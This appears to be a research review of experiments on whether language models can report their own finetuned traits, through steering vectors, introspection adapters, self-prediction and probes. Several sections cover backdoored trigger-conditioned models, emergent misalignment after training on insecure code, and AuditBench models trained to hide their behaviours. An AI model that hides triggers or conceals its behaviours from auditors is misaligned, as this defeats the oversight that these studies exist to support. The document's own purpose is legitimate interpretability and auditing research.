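| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| First principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
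| Optimized vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The vectors recover most of the effect, and the largest loss is in the word game. The comparison slightly favors the rank-1 adapters, because Bozoukov and colleagues report the best layer for each task. (Their appendix gives the larger adapter's rank as 64, not 32.) The risky-choice task is less informative than the other two because its perfect scores can't show whether one method is better than another.

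These experiments show that a vector is sufficient for the self-report, but not that it is necessary. If the vector is the only change to a model, removing it restores the original model, which is little evidence that the vector is necessary. Removing the vector from a model finetuned at every layer would be an informative test, but neither paper reports doing this.

### Self-knowledge or a disposition?

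The vector might encode something about the model, or it might only strengthen the concept of risk everywhere, including in answers about the self.

Many of the test questions don't distinguish between these possibilities. For example, any vector that makes the word "risk" more likely will produce the expected answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" In Make Me Say, a vector that favors the word "ring" will help the model pick "ring" from a list or name a film with "ring" in the title. One question is harder to pass this way because the user has just said "ring" and the model must say in one word how it feels. Separate scores for each question would help here, but Bozoukov and colleagues give only the totals.

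Numerical ratings can also mislead. *Interim Research Report* compared the extracted safety vector with the model's vocabulary and found that the closest words included "cautious", but also "reduced" and "limiting", while "thrilling" was among the furthest. A vector that partly means "less" could lower a risk rating from 80 to 20 by favouring smaller numbers, regardless of caution. Reversing the scale, so that 100 means complete caution, would separate the two effects.

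The report also describes a more direct test. It reworded ten questions about the model's attitude to risk to remove the word "you", and the vector's effect barely changed. It then added the vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn. The layers where this affected the model's answers about itself were roughly the same as those where it affected the model's choices. The report takes this as evidence that there is no separate "awareness mechanism".

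Josh Levy objected in a comment that the rewritten questions are hardly different, since "Which is better, safety or risk?" still asks for a general preference. He also noted that the vector had less effect on questions about attitudes than on actual choices, so awareness might require "something else". The authors agreed that their evidence was inconclusive, but argued that the effect sizes aren't comparable because the questions differ so much. Both points seem right. The layer test is also rather coarse, since two different circuits can easily be in the same layers.

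Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same vector. Lindsey thinks it suggests that models know their propensities partly through an introspective mechanism. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) takes it as a sign that one direction can support both a trait and the "metacognitive recognition" of that trait. A reasonable argument for this view is that training rewarded only the choices, so whatever connects them to the self-description must already have existed in the model.

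But this connection need not involve any recognition. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma on the distances and directions from known cities to "City 12345", which stood for a real city such as Tokyo. Adding a single vector at the code name gave the model some ability to identify the city. Training on one kind of answer had improved another kind, but this would not normally be called introspection. An explanation that fits both the city and risk results is that the vector activates a concept, which the model then uses in whatever it is asked to do. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bozoukov and colleagues report whether their vectors also change the model's descriptions of other people.

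A single vector may also combine two separate effects. Suppose the first number in an activation affects choices and the second affects self-descriptions. Adding (1, 1) changes both, although nothing connects them. When Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a vector for gambling with one for questionnaire answers, the gambling and the answers moved in the same direction in 91% of cases.

It is less clear why training on choices alone would produce such a mixture. The vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues built from a model's own choices strongly changed its gambling but hardly changed its self-reports. The variety of the training data may explain the difference from Gemma. Kocielnik and colleagues built each vector from choices in one game, where a preference for turning over more cards might be enough. Gemma's questions covered many situations, and perhaps only a vector for risk in general helps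 with all of them. Training a vector on a single game with the method used for Gemma would test this.

Emergent misalignment, in which models become broadly harmful after narrow finetuning, offers further evidence for the disposition view. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) finetuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and later on correct answers or secure code. They asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as good or evil. In one method, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. This makes it harder to explain the result as a simple preference for certain words.

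On a scale from 0 to 1, models rated their own harmfulness at an average of 0.62 after training on wrong trivia answers and 0.36 after training on insecure code, while the original models' ratings were near zero. Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The agreement was weaker after corrective training on trivia, when measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 but self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The models' self-ratings therefore improved more than their behavior. A model that closely monitored its behavior shouldn't show such a gap, but it could easily arise if the changes in self-ratings and behavior were separate effects of training that usually occur together.

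### Different vectors for different behaviors

If there were one general feature for self-knowledge, vectors for different learned behaviours should overlap. Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same Qwen model separately on risky choices and on insecure code, and obtained three vectors for each. The nine cosine similarities between risk and code vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Risk vectors produced correct self-descriptions about code in 18% to 22% of answers, and code vectors produced correct self-descriptions about risk in 10% or 11%. The tables give no rate for the unmodified model, so these figures may not reflect any transfer.

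The cosines are weaker evidence than they seem. This model's residual stream has about 5,000 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so −0.27 is far from chance. But activations are concentrated in some directions more than others, so moderate overlaps can arise for unimportant reasons. More seriously, the Gemma experiments showed that two vectors for the *same* behavior can differ a lot. A low cosine between the risk and code vectors therefore means little unless two independently trained risk vectors have a much higher one.

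Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each risk vector its component along a code vector. The risk vectors still worked in 92% to 100% of answers. But a vector that has a cosine of −0.27 with another keeps √(1 − 0.27²), or 96%, of its length after this removal, so the risk vectors barely changed. The poor transfer is the best evidence that the vectors are separate.

Separate vectors can still feed a shared mechanism. For example, a single circuit could turn whatever trait is active into a sentence about the speaker, reading risk along one direction and insecure code along another. Kocielnik and colleagues found a sign of such sharing within the domain of risk. Vectors from personality and risk descriptions kept most of their effect on self-reports when the researchers removed another group's directions from the vectors themselves, but only about a third when they removed those directions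 from the model's activations at every layer. This suggests that the vectors were partly separate where they entered the model but depended on common directions later. Some of this dependence may come from how the model produces numerical answers, which is unrelated to traits.

Finetuning on different data can also produce similar vectors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews experiments in which models finetuned on different harmful datasets developed nearly the same direction. Removing this direction at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that such models have some important attention heads in the same locations, and that activations at three of these locations can partly replace one another across models. However, all the models with the shared direction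 started from the same original model.

The lack of overlap between the vectors for risk and insecure code is evidence against a universal self-knowledge vector, but not evidence that each behavior has its own vector. Finetuning seems to use whatever broad concept or character fits the examples. Two harmful datasets may lead to the same character, while datasets about gambling and programming don't.

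### Behaviors behind a trigger

A stricter test uses a behavior that appears only under some condition. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, and found that the models could to some extent report having such a backdoor. To report this, a model has to describe how its behavior depends on its input, which requires more than a tendency to take risks.

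Wang and colleagues tried a version of this on Gemma. Both the LoRA adapters and the vectors learned the behavior, with accuracy near 1.0 on new examples, but both failed when the model had to report the backdoor, doing worse than the original model.

Surprisingly, a constant vector can produce a conditional behavior, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it does so through attention. At each token, attention multiplies a "query" from that token by a "key" from every earlier one, and copies most from the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose the final token's query is (1, 0) and the trigger's key is (0, 1). The trigger scores 0, so attention copies little from it. If the added vector changes the query to (1, 3), the trigger scores 3, and attention copies information from it. If that information includes the risk direction, the model takes the risky option. Without the trigger, attention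 has no such information to copy. The trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's queries at the final token, which supports this explanation.

The vector can thus make a model behave conditionally without giving it any description of the condition. The disposition view predicts this, but the failure isn't clear evidence for it, because the LoRA adapters failed too. Gemma 3 12B may be too small, or Betley and colleagues may have been lucky. A commenter on *Interim Research Report* suggested that the training may have taught the Gemma models to deny having a backdoor, since they had learned to choose safely whenever the trigger was absent and admitting to a backdoor sounds unsafe. If so, their self-reports followed the disposition even when that made the reports false. The researchers replied that they had also tried the original design, without training for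 safety, and that the original model still reported a backdoor as often as the trained ones.

### Training a model to report

Researchers have since tried to train models to describe their own learned behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) finetuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behavior, and then trained one LoRA adapter to make all of them describe their behaviors. The adapter often works on new finetuned models too. It produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, a benchmark of models trained to hide their behaviors.

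A much smaller change achieves part of this. In Qwen3-14B, one vector added at layer 20 raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the baseline, and a rank-1 adapter at one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Unlike the vectors for risk or code, this vector doesn't contain the answer. It helps models report many behaviors, so the information about each must come from that model's own finetuning. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the vector puts the model into an "introspection mode". A trained vector also helps models detect injected concepts, as a later section discusses.

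This is the closest thing to a general self-knowledge direction in these experiments, but it may only make the model talk differently. By default, models answer questions about themselves with stock phrases about being helpful, and any vector that suppresses these phrases might lead a model to reveal a learned quirk. In a small preliminary test, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* found that a vector for the role of a spy, which had been expected to suppress confessions, roughly matched the adapter's detection rate. The adapter also has many false positives. When applied to the original model, it often produces confessions to behaviors from the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense.

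In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a reporting adapter directly on the idea that finetuning leaves a linear trace. They first average the finetuned model's activations on its training prompts and subtract the average on neutral prompts, which gives a behavior direction v for each of eight layers. They then train an adapter on general questions about the model, with the loss

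L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

L_CE is the usual text-prediction loss, computed here on the continuations of generic self-descriptions. L_A is the average over layers of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)), so it pushes each activation h towards v until their cosine reaches 0.2. L_S works the same way with a direction that separates describing something in plain English from doing it. λ_A and λ_S are the weights on L_A and L_S.

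One test model answers in French when the prompt contains a rare marker. With the adapter, the model described this behaviour in response to 89% of prompts. Adding v directly to the activations, with the best settings the researchers found, made it do so for 8%. When they added too much of v, or left out a correction that kept the activations close to those of plain English, the model tended to answer in French instead of describing the behaviour.

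This result is relevant to the vectors for risk and insecure code because, in those tasks, the behavior and its description share vocabulary. A concept of risk helps a model both choose the risky option and call itself "risky". Speaking French is different from saying in English that one speaks French, and here the vector rarely produced the description. The model needed further training to describe the habit reliably. The evidence comes from one behavior, and a vector obtained by another method might do better.

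The direction still matters, because when Kutsyk and Zieliński rotated the behavior directions randomly but kept their lengths and the angles between them, none of 500 answers was a correct report. They also trained adapters for five stages of the French model's finetuning. Reports were rare until the model had learned the behavior, then became much more common. The adapter therefore does more than repeat the training data. But the experimenters choose v and train the model to keep it active, so the method may be closer to translating a direction into English than to revealing something the model could already access about itself.

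Across seven behaviors and one control model without a hidden behavior, the method had an average hit rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the adapter of Shenoy and colleagues. A hit means that at least one of five answers to a prompt was correct. Even if each answer had only an independent 20% chance of being correct, the hit rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Of all the method's answers, 29% described a behavior that the model didn't have, compared with 59% for the older adapter.

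Both methods mostly fail to identify the trigger. With an adapter, a model may correctly report that it switches to French but invent a condition for the switch, such as a greeting in Spanish. Shenoy and colleagues saw something similar in models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With their adapter, the models often reported the harmful compliance but never mentioned the cipher. They point out that the cipher names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce. Finetuning may leave a trace of the behaviour that is much easier to put into words than any trace of its trigger.

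### Traits that nobody has just trained

All of these experiments depend on comparing a model before and after a deliberate change. An ordinary model's caution or flattery developed over long training along with everything else, so there is no version from just before the trait appeared to subtract. A single vector can be the easiest way to *add* a trait even if the model normally produces it in a more complicated way.

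Shenoy and colleagues compared hidden behaviors implanted before and after they trained the reporting adapter. When they implanted the behavior after training the adapter, it elicited correct descriptions in 22% and 26% of cases for two behaviors. When the behavior was already in the model before that training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Even this earlier behavior had been implanted recently by finetuning, so the drop could be larger for a model's natural traits.

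Trait directions in ordinary models are also less specific than their names suggest. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained probes for five traits in a Qwen model and turned them into steering vectors. The vectors mostly changed one thing, how readily the model acts on its own instead of asking the user. The probe for risk predicted its labels about as well as the probe for eagerness to use tools (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but the risk vector only suppressed the model's activity and never made it act more boldly.

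How a model describes itself also depends on the format of the conversation. The Gemma researchers, following Betley and colleagues, left out the usual chat formatting because the model tended to respond to it by saying that it was a language model and had no personality. *As a Language Model* (2026) studied the voice of these disclaimers in models without special finetuning and found that the chat format triggers it and that steering can reproduce it. The voice in which models claim to have experiences lies along a separate direction, not at the opposite end of the same one. A model's self-description can therefore change with its voice while its information about its own traits stays the same.

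When researchers ask ordinary models about their behaviour, the answers contain little that is specific to the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback, and compared the answers with measured rates on nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were given the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. These results are compatible with the finetuning results because the paper tested a harder task, which was to predict the situations in which a model is more likely to misbehave. One word is enough to describe a model that takes nearly every gamble, but describing a model that gives in to pushback more often about law than about physics requires information that varies with the question, which a constant vector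 can't supply on its own.

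## Do models predict and explain their behaviour by reusing the process that produces it?

A model could say which of two apartments it would choose, or whether its answer to a question depends on a hint, by running the process that would produce the behaviour and reporting on the result. Similarly, people who are asked whether they know the words to a song often start singing it in their heads.

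A model might describe its behaviour by reusing the process that produces it, or by retrieving a self-description it learned in training. Accurate answers are consistent with both. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a model explains an answer in a separate computation, which need not use whatever produced the answer. Conversely, an explanation may depend on a hint that it never mentions, so a transcript can hide that dependence.

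### Predicting an answer without giving it

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, proposed self-simulation after asking models about their own hypothetical answers. In a typical question, they gave the model the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. They asked for a property of the answer rather than the answer itself, because a model could give the answer by ignoring the hypothetical and responding to the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

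Binder and colleagues finetuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on new kinds of prompt. Before finetuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Finetuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test whether the models used anything beyond these examples, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same records. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5% of cases, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's in 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

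The training examples gave only a model's most likely answer, but Llama's predictions also roughly matched how often it would give each alternative. In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them about GPT-4o. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%.

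Self-simulation would explain these results as a two-step process. Suppose the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount" and the model is asked for the second character of the next word it would write. Earlier layers would work out that the word is "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u". The model would then have access to something an observer lacks, but Singh and colleagues note that it need not represent its own computation as such.

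Self-simulation should fail when the answer is long, because a single pass through the network produces only one token and can't write a whole story internally. The models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character and the length of their response. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. These failures are consistent with self-simulation, but Binder and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so they had no direct evidence of the two steps.

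### Knowing oneself or knowing a close relative

A model could have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour without any self-access, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* on 21 open models, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points.

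One test compares two measures of a model's preference between sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. The direct measure is D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model assigns to each sentence. The second measure, M, is calculated from the probabilities of the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its M should match its own D better than it matches the D of a near-identical model.

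Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but the correlation between M and D was never above 0.25, even within one model. The same was true when the models had to choose the better next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The nonsense sentences and random strings have no right answer, so any match between M and D there could not come from both being correct.

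One part of the analysis needs care. Song and colleagues looked for an advantage beyond what the similarity between two models would predict, but genuine self-access need not produce one. Suppose model A's reports are its own preferences plus random noise, so that M = D_A + noise. For any other model B,

corr(M, D_B) = corr(M, D_A) × corr(D_A, D_B)

Under a simple version of self-access, if model A's reports correlate at 0.25 with its own preferences, and model B's preferences correlate at 0.8 with A's, then A's reports correlate at 0.2 with B's preferences. A plot of these correlations against similarity is a straight line, and A itself lies on it. Self-access therefore doesn't require a model's reports to match its own preferences better than similarity predicts, and the absence of such an effect is weak evidence against it. However, the models' match with themselves was lower than their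 similarity predicted, which this simple version can't explain. A better explanation is that the reports draw on knowledge of English that many models share.

This is consistent with the result of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before finetuning. Song and colleagues did no finetuning, and their only copies with different starting points were fairly small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. But their objection still applies to the comparison of Llama with GPT-4o, which are not closely related.

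In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. A judge scored the descriptions out of 100, giving 76.2 to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, 77.0 to its predecessor Llama-3-8B and 70.3 to the unrelated Qwen3-8B. On whole activations, which the training had not covered, the three models scored 49.7, 49.3 and 21.1 on a different measure. Having internal representations similar to the target's clearly helped, but a close relative benefited about as much as a copy of the target.

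Other comparisons of models with outside observers have had mixed results:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from models of other families did, even when those models were stronger.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a response. Each model did no better on itself than the other did.
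- Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own measured behaviour. An outside model with the same record made better predictions (a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19).

Lindsey concludes that LLMs model themselves better than they model others because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of how they process information. Li and colleagues' results support this view, though a closely related model may have nearly the same abstractions.

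### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A model that simulated itself would learn what it would choose, but not why. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report the reasons for their choices, using preferences the researchers had generated at random.

They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One model task was to imagine being Macbeth and choose between two condos that differed in five attributes. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and always chose the option x with the higher score

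U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where the p's are the weights and the x's are the attributes, rescaled to a common range. As a simplified example, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and noise a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.9 = 4, and one with 0.3 and 0.2 scores 16, so Macbeth chooses the second. The model saw 50 such choices for each character but never the weights.

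Plunkett and colleagues used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was applying, then asked it in separate conversations to state those weights. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The models also couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't have inferred the weights from those.

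Next, they trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

None of this rules out the possibility that the model relies on a stored description. Finetuning on Macbeth's choices could teach the model both to choose quiet condos for Macbeth and, separately, that Macbeth dislikes noise. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes the general problem. Using characters makes the problem more serious, because the model may be recalling a fact about Macbeth rather than about itself.

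Plunkett and colleagues also asked about 100 new characters, for whom they had trained no preferences. The training in self-report helped here too, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result may not answer the objection, even though finetuning can't have stored facts about these characters' weights. Common sense can influence both the choices and the reports, and the training may mainly have taught the models to express it on a scale from −100 to 100. Another model might predict the same weights about as well.

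### Accurate reports arrive late

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, which let them look directly for a shared cause. They trained adapters on Qwen3 models of five sizes, using only the characters' choices. They then measured decision performance, which is the correlation between the weights inferred from a model's choices and the weights the researchers intended. They also measured faithfulness, which is the correlation between the inferred weights and those the model reports.

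Models of every size learned to make the right choices, but in the first set of runs, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. In a better-tuned run of this model, decision performance had reached 0.82 by checkpoint 1,000, while faithfulness was only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the model had still not been trained on any self-reports.

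At checkpoint 1,000, the model's preferences already drove its choices but had little influence on its reports of them. This is a problem for the simplest linear account, in which whatever drives a choice also produces the matching self-description.

The difference seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter one layer at a time, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one. They suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough. To test this, they trained adapters on only some layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but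 faithfulness was around zero or negative when they trained only later ones.

That also fits the risk-seeking Gemma model, whose single adapter was at layer 22 of 48.

#### A test for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could recognize faithful models without reading the reports. They froze the early and late checkpoints and trained a small adapter on top of each for one new character at a time. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both chose well but only the one built on the late checkpoint reported accurately.

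The test measures how much each part of the small adapter contributes to a task. It turns the adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps. At each step, it multiplies each part's output by the effect that a slight change in that output would have on the model's answer. A part's score is the average of these products over the seven steps. Running the test on both tasks gives one list of scores for choosing and another for reporting, and the cosine between the lists measures their similarity. For example, if three parts have scores of (3, 1, 0) for choosing and (2, 1, 0) for reporting, the cosine is 0.99. If the scores for reporting are (0, 1, 3), it is 0.1.

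This test produced the averages of 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. The difference comes from which layers contributed most to each task. In faithful models, contributions to both reporting and choosing peaked at layer 38. In unfaithful models, contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49.

Such scores only estimate causal effects, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

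However, all the faithful models were built on a checkpoint with three times as much training, which might make the two tasks share more weights for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem. In that comparison, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

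The delay isn't universal. In Gemma-4 models, faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low, although a faithful 31-billion-parameter model also used early layers. When Atkinson and colleagues let the Qwen model reason in text before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. Perhaps it could work through a choice in writing and infer its preferences from that, which would be a kind of self-simulation, but one that relies on the model's own output.

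These results are good evidence that choices and accurate reports can depend on the same stored preferences, but they are not evidence that the model makes a choice internally and then examines it. If it did, the contributions to reporting would probably peak at a later layer than the contributions to choosing, but in faithful models both peaked at the same layer.

### Explanations that follow a changing model

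*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a report can follow the behaviour itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint such as "Hint: A". The training labels described the original model, so they gradually became outdated as the model's behaviour drifted during training.

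Where the trained model's old and new behaviour differed, it described the new behaviour 79% of the time, whereas a model that had only memorized the descriptions it was trained on should keep describing its old behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgments of stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. This happened only when Guo and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original; without it, the explanations fitted the original model better.

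Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on descriptions of a Llama model instead of descriptions of Qwen. The two sets of descriptions agreed on only 53% of examples, but Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

The model also learned to answer invented questions full of nonsense words, but it was not trained to explain those answers. For 90.5% of these questions, it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint. A second model that had the same explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted the first model's answers only at chance.

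Guo and colleagues tested for shared computation by patching activations, at many layers and tokens, between pairs of questions with the same hint but different outcomes. They measured the effect of each patch on both the answer and the explanation, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is unavoidable, because the explanation prompt contains the original question, which the model processes in the same way in both cases. The model trained without the penalty is therefore the more useful comparison, and its correlation was 0.527. The difference suggests that training made the explanation depend on more of what determines the answer. It doesn't show that the model first computes an answer and then reads it, since the answer and the explanation could both draw on an earlier representation of how persuasive the hint is.

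### Attention diffusion

*Me, Myself, and π* studies a harder version of self-prediction, in which a model must predict a decision it would normally reach through a long chain of reasoning. The paper describes a mechanism, attention diffusion, in which the model spreads its attention over more of the prompt when predicting itself than when answering directly.

The task uses 196 two-option ethical dilemmas, selected because other models disagreed about them. The researchers let a model reason about each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option. They then asked it to answer without reasoning, giving either its immediate judgment or a prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning. For GPT 5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned conclusions than the immediate judgments were.

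To find a mechanism, they compared the two kinds of prompt in Qwen3-32B. Applying the model's final projection to each layer showed that its preferences began to diverge at layer 60 of 64. At this layer, they calculated the entropy of the last token's attention weights over all earlier tokens, which is higher when the weights are more even. For example, the entropy is about 0.94 for weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and 1.39 for four equal weights. On average, the entropy was 0.53 higher when the model was predicting itself. Copying the more even attention pattern into the run for the immediate judgment reproduced 23.9% of the change in the model's preference.

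The paper suggests that spreading attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, like the one a chain of reasoning would produce. But the two prompts differ in wording and length. The prediction prompt asks the model to imagine a "future version" of itself and to focus on its biases, and a longer prompt gives attention more tokens to spread over. Testing a prompt of the same length about another model's decision would show whether the effect depends on the model predicting its own.

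More cautious predictions could also explain part of the result for GPT 5.2. The paper measures closeness by KL divergence, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the reasoned conclusion gives option A a probability of 0.2. An immediate judgment of 0.95 has a divergence of 1.91, but a prediction of 0.6 has a divergence of only 0.33, even though it still favours A. In Qwen, the change appears so late, and attention explains so little of it (about a quarter), that most of the process remains unknown.

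In a simpler experiment from the same paper, the researchers finetuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with random words. The model could then predict its first word, although it hadn't been trained to. The prediction and the behaviour are the same word, so the model only needed to produce the word it had learned to associate with the question.

### Would a shared process rule out a linear code?

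Self-simulation needs several stages in sequence, but each stage could still pass its result to the next along a single direction. In the Mount Fuji example, the middle layers could write "Fuji" into the residual stream as a fixed vector, and a later layer could read it and look up the second letter. Adding the vector for "Everest" at the right layer should then change the model's prediction from "u" to "v". If it did, the linear account would correctly describe what the model stores between the two stages, but it would be wrong that no further computation takes place.

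The characters' preferences show even more clearly how the two accounts can both be partly right. To choose between options A and B, the model has to calculate

U(A) − U(B) = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + p₅d₅

where each d is the difference between the options on one attribute. The weights come from training and the differences from the prompt, so the model has to multiply two quantities that both vary, which no linear readout of its activations can do. To report its preferences, however, it needs only the p's. If it stored each one along its own direction, five projections would be enough to read them, and the same linear code could serve both a simple report and a non-linear choice.

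The experiments rule out a single constant vector that contains the whole self-description, because the models reported five different weights for each of 100 characters. The experiments don't show whether the model stores the reported weights linearly, because Atkinson and colleagues compared parts of an adapter's weights rather than directions in activation space, and Guo and colleagues patched whole activations.

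If steering with a vector raised the weight that a faithful model gives to noise, in both its choices and its reports, without changing the other four weights, that would be strong evidence for a linear code. Blocking the comparison between the two options while leaving the stored weights intact would show whether the model has to simulate a choice before it can report its preferences.

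## When a probe finds a model's confidence or awareness of testing, does the model use it to describe itself?

Researchers have found linear directions for many states that vary between prompts, including whether a model recognizes a name, how likely its answer is to be right, and whether the prompt looks like a test. Such a direction matters for self-knowledge only if it affects both the model's behaviour and what the model says about itself. These two effects need separate experiments, because a state may change what a model does without changing how it describes itself.

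Confidence has been studied the longest. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that the probabilities models give to their answers on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions are well calibrated (answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time).

### Recognizing a name without recalling the facts

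Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a simpler way a model could judge whether it knows something than trying to retrieve it and checking the result. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the activation at the last token of each name into features, and looked for features that were active only on known names or only on unknown ones.

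To find features that generalize across the four types of entity, they scored each feature by its worst result among the types. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, a difference of 0.85. If the difference for songs is only 0.30, and that is the lowest of the four, the feature's score is 0.30. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers. One of them was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

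In Gemma 2 2B, these features score best at around layer 9. Attention heads in later layers, such as 18 and 20, copy the requested fact from the name to the end of the prompt. The model can therefore represent Wilson Brown as unfamiliar without relying on a failed attempt to recall his birthplace. People can likewise tell that a name is unfamiliar before they try to remember anything about the person.

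Recognition also affects retrieval, though, so the two processes are not fully separate. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction at a familiar name, the later heads attended less to that name. Adding the "known" direction had the opposite effect. If adding the "unknown" direction makes a model respond that it can't answer, the response may reflect the model's assessment of its own knowledge, or the model may have lost access to the fact.

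Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations. The features came from the base model, before any chat training, so finetuning seems to have put an existing distinction to a new use.

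The effect on explicit self-reports was much smaller. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, yes or no. The unmodified model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. The two directions shifted this preference slightly in the expected way.

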